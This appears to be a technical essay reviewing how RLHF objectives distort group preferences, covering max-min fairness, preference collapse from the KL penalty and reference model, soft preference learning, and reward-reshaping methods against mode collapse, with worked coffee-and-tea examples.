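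The extended version reports a dialogue test in which the majority was the worst-off group. The minority cared only about helpfulness, while the majority gave 70% weight to harmlessness. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's average score from −0.038 to 0.017, but the majority's fell from −0.119 to −0.329. Mukherjee and colleagues consider this encouraging because the majority's win rate rose slightly, from 41% to 43%. By the max-min standard, the result is worse because the lowest group's score fell.

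### Coffee, tea or water

With perfect reward estimates, it would still be an open question whether the lowest group's reward is the right thing to maximise. Suppose that 80% of users like coffee best and 20% like tea best, and that both groups find water acceptable. Their rewards are:

| Group | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee group (80%) | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Tea group (20%) | 0 | 2 | 1.2 |

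Three aims give three different policies, if we leave out the KL penalty:

| Policy | Coffee | Tea | Water | Coffee group's reward | Tea group's reward | Average over users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average reward | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Max-min | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Proportional to first choices | 80% | 20% | 0% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.36 |

The two groups' rewards add up to 2 for coffee, 2 for tea and 2.4 for water. No mixture of drinks can total more than 2.4, so the group with the lower reward can't get more than 1.2. Max-min chooses water every time because that is the only way to reach 1.2.

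The tea group is much better off than under the average-reward policy, but the max-min policy has still collapsed to a single answer, which is nobody's favourite. It gives tea no probability, so the model's answers no longer show that anyone likes tea. *Fair mixing* (2017), which studies how to divide probability among options, proposes that if a fifth of the people agree on an option, they should be able to have it chosen a fifth of the time.

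Max-min also ignores the size of the groups when it does mix answers. If water weren't an option, it would suggest coffee and tea half the time each, whether the groups split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. Kim and colleagues criticise policies that flip suddenly when a slim majority changes sides. Max-min avoids that flip here, but only because it ignores how many people are on each side.

A KL penalty softens the collapse without bringing the proportions back. The lowest of several rewards is also the smallest weighted average one can make from them. It follows that the max-min policy is the ordinary RLHF optimum for some weighted average of the groups' rewards:

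π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(Σ_u w_u · r_u(x,y) / β)

Averaging over users would set each weight w_u to the group's share of the population. Max-min instead uses the weights that make the optimum's score as low as possible, regardless of group size. In the example, both weights are one half. If the reference model gives the drinks equal probability and β is 0.1, the policy suggests water 79% of the time and coffee and tea 11% each.

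The example also assumes that a reward of 1.2 means the same thing for both groups. Comparisons can't establish this, because a Bradley–Terry model learns only the gaps between rewards. Adding 2 to all of the tea group's rewards would not change its choices, but the max-min policy would then always choose coffee, giving each group a reward of 2. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons leave such constants undetermined, and fix them through assumptions about the form of the reward. These assumptions make the groups' rewards mathematically comparable, but give no reason to believe that equal rewards mean people are equally well served. A developer would need some further basis for comparison, such as each group's improvement over the reference model, and the choice of basis could change which group is worst off.

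The method is also limited because it averages each group's reward over all prompts. A group could lose every dispute about religion and still not count as the worst off if it does well enough on prompts about recipes.

### How much weight should a tiny group have?

If only one user in a hundred belonged to the tea group, max-min would still choose water. The other 99 would each lose 0.8 compared with always getting coffee, a total of 79.2, so that one person could gain 1.2. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) shows that this is inherent in egalitarian rules. When two people disagree, such a rule selects a compromise, which stays the same however many people join one side. A majoritarian rule would select the larger side's view, so no rule can be both egalitarian and majoritarian.

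The objection becomes more practical when the groups are inferred. Expectation-maximisation fits as many groups as the developer specifies, and a small one may consist of careless labellers or people who exaggerated their dislikes to gain influence. MaxMin-RLHF would protect their reward as much as a real minority's.

There is also a theoretical argument for averaging, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) bases on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that individuals and society both judge gambles by expected utility, that society treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Society must then rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. Max-min breaks the expected-utility assumption. In the example, it gives coffee and tea each a value of 0, since each leaves one group with nothing, but it gives a coin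 toss between them a value of 1. Under expected utility, a gamble can't be better than all of its possible results. A defender of max-min can answer that a coin toss gives both groups a chance, and that a theory that assigns no value to this leaves out fairness.

The main reply to the tiny-group objection is that max-min sets a floor, which should protect small groups as well as large ones. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* recommends a maximin rule when people want to guarantee a minimum level of satisfaction. Gopinadh and colleagues hold that a fair training objective must not systematically disadvantage any preference group, which would include small ones. Max-min is also more transparent. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooled labels combine people's preferences by an implicit rule, while methods such as MaxMin-RLHF make the rule explicit, so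 that people can argue about it.

This reply is strongest where the small group has much more at stake than the others. If a college-advice chatbot mentions the Pell Grant, richer students spend a few extra seconds reading, and a poorer student may get to college. The reply is much weaker for drinks, where nobody suffers greatly and max-min takes coffee away from 99 people. Comparisons don't record how much is at stake, so the method can't tell these cases apart by itself.

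Developers could also compromise between the average and max-min rules. *Fair mixing* describes a familiar way to do this, which is to maximise the sum of the logarithms of people's rewards. With the original 80/20 split, the resulting policy would suggest coffee half the time and water the other half. The coffee group would get 1.6, as under the proportional policy, and the tea group would get 0.6 instead of 0.4, though it would never get tea.

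## Collapse with a perfect reward model

Separate rewards and max-min training both address the problem that a pooled reward can misrepresent people. Xiao and colleagues (first posted in 2024, published in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 2025) show that even when the reward is exactly right, the standard objective produces a policy whose preference proportions differ from the labellers'. Earlier work had mostly blamed the reward model, either because one reward can't express everybody's preferences or because the reward model overfits a limited set of comparisons. If the objective itself causes the mismatch, more comparisons and better reward models won't be enough to fix it.

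### Multiplying the odds

The argument starts from the optimum derived earlier, π ∝ π_ref · exp(r/β). Divide the policy's probability of suggesting coffee by its probability of suggesting tea, and the normalising constant cancels:

π(coffee)/π(tea) = [π_ref(coffee)/π_ref(tea)] · exp((r_coffee − r_tea)/β)

If a share p of labellers prefer coffee, an exact Bradley–Terry reward model has a gap r_coffee − r_tea of ln[p/(1 − p)]. Substituting this gives

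policy odds = reference odds × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

The policy matches the labellers if β is 1 and the reference model gives both drinks the same probability. Otherwise, any match is a coincidence. The formula applies to direct preference optimisation too.

The table shows how often the optimal policy suggests coffee.

| Labellers who prefer coffee | Reference model suggests coffee | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
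|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 98.3% |
| 60% | 20% | 20.7% | 27.3% | 93.5% |
| 60% | 80% | 80.6% | 85.7% | 99.6% |
| 51% | 50% | 50.1% | 51.0% | 59.9% |
| 51% | 20% | 20.1% | 20.6% | 27.2% |

### Amplification and inheritance

The first row shows amplification. Labellers favour coffee by 1.5 to 1, and at β = 0.1 the formula raises those odds to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The minority's share falls from 40% to 1.7%, although the reward model recorded it correctly and the reference model favoured neither option. A 51/49 split is amplified much less, because its odds are so close to 1 that their tenth power is only about 1.5.

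If the reference model gives two responses equal probability, 61.3% support is enough at β = 0.1 for one of them to end up with over 99% of the probability. Xiao and colleagues give a higher threshold of 70% for the same β. At β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used for their summaries, 55.7% support is enough. These figures assume that the rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale, where a gap of 0.41 means a 60/40 split. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving β.

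In the second row, the policy inherits the bias of the reference model, which suggests tea four times as often as coffee. At β = 1, the policy suggests coffee only 27.3% of the time, though most labellers prefer it. A larger β lowers this share further because it keeps the policy closer to the reference model. With a small β, the policy suggests coffee 93.5% of the time, far more than the share of labellers who prefer it.

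A small β amplifies the majority's preference, while a large β carries over the reference model's leaning, which may go against the majority. The extreme case that Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse comes from this inherited leaning, so it can eliminate the majority's opinion. Penn DBEI, the University of Pennsylvania department where Xiao and several of the other researchers work, summarises the paper as showing that training on human feedback often favours majority opinions. That describes amplification but leaves out collapse against the majority.

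A developer could choose β so that the two distortions cancel on one prompt, but other prompts would need different values. If labellers split 60/40 in favour of coffee and the reference model prefers tea by four to one, a β of about 0.23 gives 60% coffee. With the same split and an even reference model, the same β gives 86%. With the original reference model and a 70/30 split, it gives 91%. To find the right β for each prompt, the developer would have to know both the labellers' split and the reference model's odds.

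Xiao and colleagues allow that a β other than 1 can help if the reward model is wrong. The policy depends on the rewards only through r/β, so β can correct a reward model that exaggerates or understates every gap between rewards. Suppose overfitting has doubled the gaps, so that a 60/40 split looks like 69/31. With an even reference model, β = 2 would restore 60/40. They say reward models typically overfit. If overfitting means exaggerated gaps, correcting them requires a β above 1, and the small values in common use would push the policy further from the labellers' preferences.

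### Two old models

To see how strongly real reference models favor some responses over others, Xiao and colleagues ran standard RLHF on two small, long-superseded models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. They used a public dataset of comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness, with 112,000 examples for training and 12,500 for testing. They used 20% of the data for supervised fine-tuning, 40% for the reward model and 40% for reinforcement learning.

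For each prompt they generated two responses at random, y₁ and y₂, and calculated the first one's share of the reference model's probability:

p_ref(y₁) = π_ref(y₁) / [π_ref(y₁) + π_ref(y₂)]

For both models, these shares clustered near 0 and 1. The reward model's probabilities for the same pairs were much more evenly spread. Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that preference collapse occurs in practice, since a reference share close to 0 or 1 is hard to shift with any reward. At β = 1, a response that starts with 1% needs the support of 99% of labellers to reach an even split.

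The histograms describe the reference models, though, and collapse is a property of the trained policy. Another measurement provides some evidence about the policies. Xiao and colleagues calculated the same kind of share for each trained policy and measured its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reward model's probabilities, averaged over test prompts. With β at 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the averages were 1.53, 1.98 and 2.23 for Llama, and 1.16, 1.20 and 1.17 for OPT. Xiao and colleagues divided the reward by β in these experiments, so the target changed along with the penalty. The rise in the Llama figures is therefore not reliable evidence that a heavier penalty moves the policy away from the labellers.

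The size of the averages is more informative, because amplification can't explain it. If a policy always chose the response the reward model preferred, the divergence could not exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, since the reward model gives that response a probability of at least one half. A policy that exaggerated the reward model's preferences less completely would have a lower divergence. All six averages are well above 0.69, so on many pairs the policies must have favoured the response with the lower reward or been far less decided than the reward model.

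The first of these is more likely, because training had barely changed the policies. At β = 1, their divergence from the reference model was 0.01 for Llama and 0.00 for OPT, apparently averaged per token. Their probabilities were therefore still mostly the reference model's, which were close to 0 or 1. This looks like strong evidence of inheritance, provided that the probability of a whole response is some indication of what a model favours.

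### Whether a sentence's probability is an opinion

Xiao and colleagues are unsure of the exact cause of the lopsided probabilities but suggest that response length may be responsible. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which is below one, so it shrinks roughly exponentially with length. Two responses of different lengths will then have very different probabilities, whatever they recommend.

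In their results, the Llama policy trained at β = 1 had a perplexity of 4.82, so it typically gave each token a probability of about 1 in 4.8. At that rate, a response ten tokens shorter than another is about seven million times as probable. If those ten tokens were a polite opening, the calculation would show a near-total preference for the answer without it.

Equal lengths wouldn't solve this. The policy's responses averaged 108 tokens. If two responses of that length differ by 5% in their average log-probability per token, one is almost 5,000 times as probable as the other. Small differences add up over a hundred tokens, so we should expect shares near 0 and 1 from almost any pair of long texts, even if the model had no leaning on the subject. The reward model gives each response a single score instead of multiplying probabilities across tokens, which is probably much of the reason its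 probabilities look more moderate.

A more basic problem is that people can express one opinion in many ways. A model might suggest tea 60% of the time, using 600 different sentences with a probability of 0.1% each, and coffee 40% of the time, using 40 sentences with a probability of 1% each. If we compare one sentence of each kind, coffee gets 91% of their combined probability, even though the model suggests tea more often. To find out which drink the model favours, we would have to add up the probabilities of all the sentences that recommend each one, or simply generate a few hundred answers and count.

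Many of the pairs may involve no difference of opinion. Xiao and colleagues drew two responses at random and did not check whether the responses took different positions. One of their example prompts is a question about why birds migrate south for the winter. That question has a correct answer, so preference matching isn't meant to apply to it.

The theory survives these objections better than the measurements do. The probability that the policy recommends coffee is the sum over all responses that recommend it:

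π(coffee) ∝ Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

If every response that recommends the same drink has the same reward, the reward term factors out of the sum. The odds formula then holds for opinions, with the reference model's total probability for each opinion replacing its probability for one sentence. If rewards differ among responses that recommend the same drink, a small β gives extra weight to the highest-scoring wording, so an opinion can also lose probability because its best version is written slightly worse than another opinion's.

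Researchers have not yet established how lopsided reference models are when they count opinions rather than whole responses. Kumar and colleagues' results on OLMo-3-7B's advice give a rough idea. The fine-tuned model favoured reassuring replies by odds of 2.4 to 1, and direct preference optimisation then multiplied those odds by about 1.5. These figures are totals over many different requests, so they don't test the formula. But they suggest that a reference model's leaning can matter more than the preference data, even when it is far below the millions to one that whole-response probabilities produce.

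### Other penalties

If the reference model causes the inheritance, one might hope that a different measure of distance would weaken its hold. The Kullback–Leibler divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences, which compare the policy with the reference model through a convex function f:

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y) · f(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To find the best policy for another f, set the derivative of the objective to zero while keeping the probabilities' sum at one. This gives r(y) − β · f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = λ, where λ is the same for every response, and therefore

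π(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹((r(y) − λ)/β)

The reference model's probability is still a factor for any choice of f. Changing f only changes how the reward is converted into the number that multiplies this probability. Xiao and colleagues reach the same conclusion, although their published formula omits λ. The omission doesn't matter for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because the inverse of f′ is an exponential and λ cancels when the probabilities are normalized, but it changes the values the formula gives for other divergences.

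For example, the χ² divergence has f(u) = (u − 1)²/2. The multiplying factor is then 1 + (r(y) − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. The table compares the two penalties when 60% of labellers prefer coffee.

| Reference model suggests coffee | β | Coffee with the KL penalty | Coffee with the χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60.0% | 60.1% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 98.3% | 100% |
| 20% | 1 | 27.3% | 26.5% |
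| 20% | 0.1 | 93.5% | 84.9% |

A reference model that favours tea lowers the policy's share of coffee suggestions in much the same way under both penalties. With an even reference model and a small β, the χ² penalty does worse because the policy never suggests tea. Xiao and colleagues point out that f-divergences other than Kullback–Leibler generally fail to match the labellers' preferences, even with β set to 1 and an equal split in the reference model. Under χ², the error is only a tenth of a percentage point for a 60/40 split, but if 90% of labellers prefer coffee, the policy always suggests it.

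A χ² penalty can be preferable for other reasons. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose a method based on one to prevent overoptimisation, in which training raises a policy's score on an imperfect reward model but makes the policy worse. This problem doesn't arise here because the reward model is perfect.

The bias would disappear if β were 1 and the reference model were uniform, giving every response the same probability. A uniform reference model is feasible when the only responses are two drinks, but not when the responses are text. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10^45 different sequences of just ten tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish. The policy keeps writing sentences because the reference model gives gibberish a low probability. Developers want to keep that low probability, but the formula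 treats it the same way as the reference model's low probability for tea.

### Stopping early

Developers can also end training before the policy reaches the optimum. Xiao and colleagues infer from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, then at OpenAI, that OpenAI used early stopping. They accept that early stopping reduces the bias but argue that it can't remove the bias completely, because training still moves the policy toward the wrong optimum.

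Early stopping works much better against amplification than against inheritance. With the 60/40 split, an even reference model and β = 0.1, training moves coffee from 50% towards 98.3%. Stopping as it passes 60% would match the split exactly, but other prompts reach their own targets at different times, and training stops for all of them at once.

If the reference model prefers tea by four to one and β = 1, the policy starts at 20% coffee and moves towards 27.3%. It never comes near 60%, and stopping early leaves it further away. In this respect early stopping resembles a larger β, which also limits amplification of the majority preference by keeping more of the reference model's leaning.

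### Above zero, but not by much

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) argues that a KL penalty rules out collapse altogether. In its setup, one model learns to insert plausible mistakes into correct mathematical solutions, and another learns to catch them. The first model would be of little use if it kept making the same mistake. The proof that the penalty prevents this assumes that the reference model has full support, meaning that it gives every possible output a probability above zero. The optimal policy multiplies that probability by an exponential, which is always positive, so every output keeps a probability above zero.

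The proof is correct, and it exposes a gap in the most extreme version of the argument for collapse. Xiao and colleagues illustrate preference collapse with a reference probability of exactly 0, which the policy can never raise. Ordinary language models never assign a probability of exactly 0, so strictly speaking this case doesn't arise.

But the guarantee is only that the probability of the minority's answer isn't zero, and it can still be tiny. With an even reference model and a 60/40 split, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 gives the minority's answer about once in 3,300 responses. At β = 0.01, a model that answered the question a billion times a day would be expected to give that answer about once in a million years. Both policies have full support, but they have collapsed in practice, because users won't normally see the answer that 40% of labellers preferred. Developers often make this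 worse by having the model sample only from its more probable tokens, which can reduce a small probability to zero.

The tuned model also inherits the reference model's preferences. If the reference model prefers tea to coffee by 99 to 1 and 60% of people prefer coffee, the tuned model chooses coffee 1.5% of the time at β = 1. Even at β = 0.1, which greatly amplifies the majority preference, it chooses coffee only 37% of the time.

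Juneja and colleagues themselves remark that the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs as the weight of the penalty approaches zero. Their appendix also contains an identity that helps explain where both distortions come from:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + Σ_y π(y) · log π_ref(y)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. The second term is higher when the policy favours responses that were already likely under the reference model. In the RLHF objective, β multiplies both terms. The policy inherits the reference model's preferences through the second term, and it amplifies the labellers' majority preference when β is below 1, because the entropy term is then too weak to balance the reward. Xiao and colleagues propose dropping the second term and giving the entropy term a weight of exactly 1, which would make the policy's odds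 match the labellers'.

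## Reweighting the penalty and rescaling the reward

The KL penalty has two terms, one that favours entropy in the policy and one that keeps the policy close to the reference model. Soft preference learning, proposed by Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, changes the optimum by giving the two terms separate weights.

### Separate weights for variety and the reference model

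Let a be the weight on the policy's entropy and b the weight on the reference model's log-probabilities. For one prompt, the objective is

Σ_y π(y) · [r(y) − a log π(y) + b log π_ref(y)]

Setting both weights to β gives back ordinary RLHF. To find the optimum, take out a factor of −a:

−a · Σ_y π(y) · log{ π(y) / [π_ref(y)^(b/a) · exp(r(y)/a)] }

As in the earlier derivation, this is highest when the policy is proportional to the expression in square brackets:

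π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(b/a) · exp(r(y)/a)

(The printed derivation has the wrong sign on the reference term, but its final formula is right.) If a share p of labellers prefer coffee to tea, then

policy odds = (reference odds)^(b/a) × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/a)

The weight a controls how much the policy exaggerates the labellers' split, and the ratio b/a controls how much the reference model's leaning affects the policy. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how to reduce income inequality in which four answers get 55%, 20%, 15% and 10%. If the reference model gives the four answers equal probability and both weights are 0.1, the policy gives the leading answer 99.996% of the time. Raising a to 1 lowers that to 55%.

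Slocum and colleagues say that a = 1 recovers proportional representation, though in their formal statement the reference model still weights the result. That weighting is slight when b = 0.1. If the reference model suggests tea four times as often as coffee, it shifts the odds towards tea by a factor of only 4^0.1, or about 1.15. When 60% of labellers prefer coffee, the policy then suggests coffee 56.6% of the time.

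The method also has a version without reinforcement learning, derived in the same way as DPO. Training then maximises the average of

log σ( a · log[π(y₁)/π(y₂)] − b · log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] )

where y₁ is the response that the labeller preferred and y₂ the other one.

### Temperature for whole responses

Raising the ordinary DPO optimum to the power b/a and rescaling it gives exactly the soft preference learning optimum. The ratio a/b therefore works like a sampling temperature on whole responses, and Slocum and colleagues call it the global temperature. Raising the usual temperature instead flattens the distribution for each token separately, which gives thousands of unsuitable tokens a little more probability at every step. Even a 1% chance of nonsense at each token gives a 100-token answer a 63% chance of containing some.

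Global temperature keeps responses in the same order of probability, which token-level temperature may not do, but this doesn't fully explain why the trained models stay coherent. The two kinds of temperature would be identical if each token were independent of the others. Nonsense sequences also vastly outnumber sensible ones, so at high settings the exact optimum would probably be mostly nonsense under global temperature too. The models more likely stay coherent because training starts from a fluent model, adjusts it on pairs of ordinary responses and ends well short of that optimum.

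To compare the two temperatures, Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small and now old model, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They kept b at 0.1, varied a/b from 1 to 11, and generated 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They then paired each of three quality measures with each of three diversity measures. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised token temperature on all nine pairs. It also gave a better trade-off on six of the nine than DPO with samplers that cut off improbable tokens, such as min-p.

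The downside is clearer in mathematics. In a second experiment, Slocum and colleagues trained another Mistral model and measured how often it solved school math problems in one attempt and in at least one of 128 attempts. The table compares DPO with soft preference learning at a global temperature of just 1.1.

| Problems | DPO, 1 attempt | Soft, 1 attempt | DPO, 128 attempts | Soft, 128 attempts |
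|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 34.2% | 24.3% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Medium | 9.0% | 5.8% | 85.3% | 81.1% |
| Hard | 1.4% | 1.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

More variety helps on hard problems if something can check 128 answers and pick out a correct one. Most users get only one answer, and on easy problems the chance that it was right fell by ten percentage points. When both methods used min-p, DPO did better on the hard problems in this set, while soft preference learning did better on the hard problems in a more difficult set.

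A global temperature of 1.1 is also far from the proportional setting. With b at 0.1, a is 0.11, so a 60/40 split still becomes 97.6% for the majority if the reference model gives both answers equal probability. Slocum and colleagues found that the method worked best somewhere between the ordinary setting and a = 1. They suggest that some disagreement in the training data is random error, which exaggerating the majority's choice corrects. That is a fair defence of a small a for mathematics but a much weaker one for moral questions, and the same value of a has to be used for both.

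### Sixty political statements

Slocum and colleagues claim that their models can represent a wider range of society's views. The most direct evidence is a test in which each model wrote 32 responses to each of 60 statements from the Political Compass, an online quiz about economic and social attitudes. GPT-4o-mini rated every response from 1 (strong disagreement) to 4 (strong agreement). On the median statement, ratings varied more for soft preference learning at a global temperature of 2 than for ordinary DPO, and about as much as for DPO at a token temperature of 1.4.

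This measures spread but doesn't compare it to anyone's opinions. A model that picked a stance at random would score well, whatever the population thought. The ratings also pick up noise. One response from DPO at 1.4 broke down into fragments of code and several languages, and its readable part called the statement "partially valid", yet GPT-4o-mini rated the response as strong agreement. Slocum and colleagues' responses were more coherent, so less of their spread probably comes from noise.

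They also found that their models' confidence on two factual multiple-choice tests matched their accuracy better than DPO's did, with similar overall accuracy. Those questions have correct answers, so being right 70% of the time when 70% confident is different from giving an opinion that 70% of people hold.

### Equally good answers with an unequal start

A developer can also leave the penalty alone and change the reward. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) approach this by examining how many good answers the standard optimum keeps. They start from the odds formula. When β is 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one response about 10^43 times as probable as another with the same reference probability.

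If two responses earn equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between them at every β. Equal rewards are normal in mathematics and programming, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. A correct method that the reference model rarely uses will therefore stay rare relative to the common one, even if the penalty is weakened. "Collapse" is a little strong for this, since the optimum only preserves an imbalance already in the reference model.

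When a response has the higher reward but the lower reference probability, a particular β makes the two equally likely:

β = (gap in reward) / (gap in log reference probability)

In one simulation, the two responses had rewards of 0.75 and 1 and log-probabilities of −4.05 and −5.95, so the policy should switch from favoring the first to favoring the second when β falls below 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. GX-Chen and colleagues found that the policy did give the higher probability to the first response at β = 0.15 and to the second at β = 0.10.

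### Reversing the penalty

Standard RLHF uses the reverse KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the policy's responses. The forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's responses. Textbooks describe reverse KL as seeking one peak of a distribution and forward KL as covering all the peaks, so some researchers have tried forward KL to get more diverse responses.

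GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the textbook contrast comes from fitting distributions that are too simple. When one fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks, reverse KL settles on one peak, while forward KL stretches over both. A distribution flexible enough to have two peaks can match the data under either. In RLHF, moreover, the penalty is only part of the objective. With a forward penalty, the optimum is

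π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. As with other f-divergences, two equally good responses keep their original odds.

The forward penalty softens amplification considerably. With an even reference model, β at 0.1 and a 60/40 split, the minority's drink keeps 10.8% of the probability, against 1.7% under the reverse penalty. At β = 0.001 it keeps about 0.1%, whereas the reverse penalty would leave it less than one part in 10^175. The 2025 preprint says that coverage depends mainly on factors other than the type of KL. The abstract of the conference version, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), lists the type of penalty alongside its strength, the reward and the reference model, which fits these figures better.

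### Paying more for unlikely answers

GX-Chen and colleagues use the equal-probability condition to build a new reward. They choose a threshold τ, above which a response counts as good, and an anchor z, the good response with the highest reference probability. Responses below the threshold keep their reward. Every good response y gets

r̄(y) = r(z) + β · [log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

A good response gets a larger bonus the less likely it was under the reference policy. Substituting the modified reward r̄ into the standard optimum, π_ref(y) · exp(r̄(y)/β), cancels π_ref(y) and leaves π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β). This value is the same for every good response, so they all end up equally probable.

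In one test, Qwen2.5-3B had to pick 1 or 2 at random and got a reward of 1 for either answer in the right format. Under ordinary training, in all but one run, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers. With the new reward, in many runs it gave both numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

The results for creative requests are weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with two standard algorithms and with their own reward, then counted the distinct ideas among ten answers to each test prompt. The untrained model averaged 4.0 ideas, the standard algorithms 3.9 and 4.0, and the new reward 4.1 with a reverse penalty and 4.6 with a forward one, each with a standard error of about 0.25. Standard training had hardly reduced the number of ideas, so there was little collapse to repair. Answers from the models trained with the new reward scored higher on a separate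 reward model, but by embedding similarity they were no more varied than answers after standard training, and less varied than the untrained model's. GX-Chen and colleagues nevertheless present the method on their project page as improving diversity without loss of quality.

All these tests, and the mathematical benchmarks in *SAGE* (2026), concern equally acceptable answers. *SAGE* reshapes the reference distribution instead of the reward.

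### Dividing the reward by popularity

GX-Chen and colleagues' formula can't fully explain the results of the 1-or-2 test. The untrained model was more likely to answer 1, and most of the collapsed runs gave only 1s, but some gave only 2s. An optimum that preserves the original odds would still favor 1, so the path training takes must also affect the outcome.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study that route. In their model, the policy picks one of several outcomes, each with a probability p proportional to exp(z), and training moves the numbers z along the gradient of average reward. If A is an outcome's reward minus the current average, then

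rate of change of log(p_i/p_j) = p_i · A_i − p_j · A_j

Training reinforces an outcome only when the policy produces it, so each outcome's update is multiplied by its probability. A more probable outcome can therefore gain probability faster than an equally good but less probable one.

Suppose half of a policy's answers are unusable and earn a reward of 0, while 30% suggest coffee and 20% suggest tea, both of which earn 1. Under this equation, the split between coffee and tea shifts from 60/40 to about 83/17 by the time training has cut the unusable answers to 1%. The change in split has no effect on the average reward, because coffee and tea earn the same.

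In Sinha and colleagues' equation, the feedback that causes collapse requires at least one worse outcome, although they call collapse unavoidable even with equal rewards. If every outcome earns the same reward, each advantage A is zero and the probabilities don't change. A KL penalty also changes the gradient, and for equally good outcomes it pulls the odds back towards the reference model's, although they say the equation holds regardless of the penalty.

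Their remedy is to divide each reward by the outcome's current probability, which they call inverse probability scaling. Training has to treat that probability as a fixed number when it calculates the gradient. Otherwise the average of r/p would simply be the sum of all the rewards, which no policy can change. The numbers z then move according to

rate of change of z_i = r_i − p_i · (sum of all rewards)

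This is zero when each outcome's probability equals its share of the total reward. Sinha and colleagues prove that the idealised process converges to that point if no reward is negative. Outcomes with equal rewards then end up with equal probabilities, whatever their initial probabilities were.

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. In practice, p is estimated as an outcome's frequency in that group, and each reward is divided by the frequency of its outcome. A lower limit on the frequency stops rare outcomes from causing huge updates.

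One test had two destinations on a grid, with equal rewards but 35 routes to one and 7 to the other. A policy trained with ordinary GRPO ended up almost always going to the destination with 35 routes, while one trained with the scaled version kept visiting both. Sinha and colleagues then trained Gemma-3 4B on puzzles with several valid solutions and measured the share of those solutions it found in a fixed number of samples.

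| Puzzle | GRPO | With scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are far larger than GX-Chen and colleagues' on creative requests. The 43.9% comes from the best of the 15 settings of group size and frequency limit that Sinha and colleagues tried, but even the worst, at 17.6%, was slightly above plain GRPO. Both teams also report finding more high-scoring molecules in drug-design tests, but their reward formulas and target proteins differ, so those results don't show which method is better.

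### Three objectives on the same prompt

The table shows how often each optimum suggests coffee if the reference model suggests it 20% of the time. In the first column of results, the drinks are equally good. In the others, 60% or 90% of labellers prefer coffee. The rewards are on the Bradley–Terry scale, and both drinks meet the threshold for a good answer.

| Objective | Equally good | 60% prefer coffee | 90% prefer coffee |
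|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF, β = 0.1 | 20% | 93.5% | over 99.9% |
| Soft preference learning, a = 0.2, b = 0.1 | 33.3% | 79.2% | over 99.9% |
| Soft preference learning, a = 1, b = 0.1 | 46.5% | 56.6% | 88.7% |
| Threshold and anchor | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Inverse probability scaling, using exp(r) | 50% | 60% | 90% |

The threshold method gives the desired result when two drinks are equally good. When people disagree, it gives the minority's drink half the probability whether 40% or 10% of labellers want it. But if tea falls just below the threshold, it gets no bonus, and the 60/40 case goes back to 93.5% coffee. For requests without a checkable answer, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile of the sampled rewards, which could easily exclude a minority's preferred response.

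The last row depends on replacing the reward r with exp(r), which Sinha and colleagues don't propose. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so the proportions of raw scores depend on an arbitrary choice. For the 60/40 split, scores of 0.41 and 0 give 100% coffee, but adding 1 to both gives 58%. Exponentiating the scores gives odds of 1.5 to 1 regardless of the constant added.

Finding more valid graphs or molecules is evidence only for the first column of results. To test the other two, researchers would need to train on comparisons from people with a known split of opinion and count how often the policy takes each side. None of the three papers does this. Slocum and colleagues' political test comes closest, but it has no population whose split of opinion can be compared with the policy's answers.

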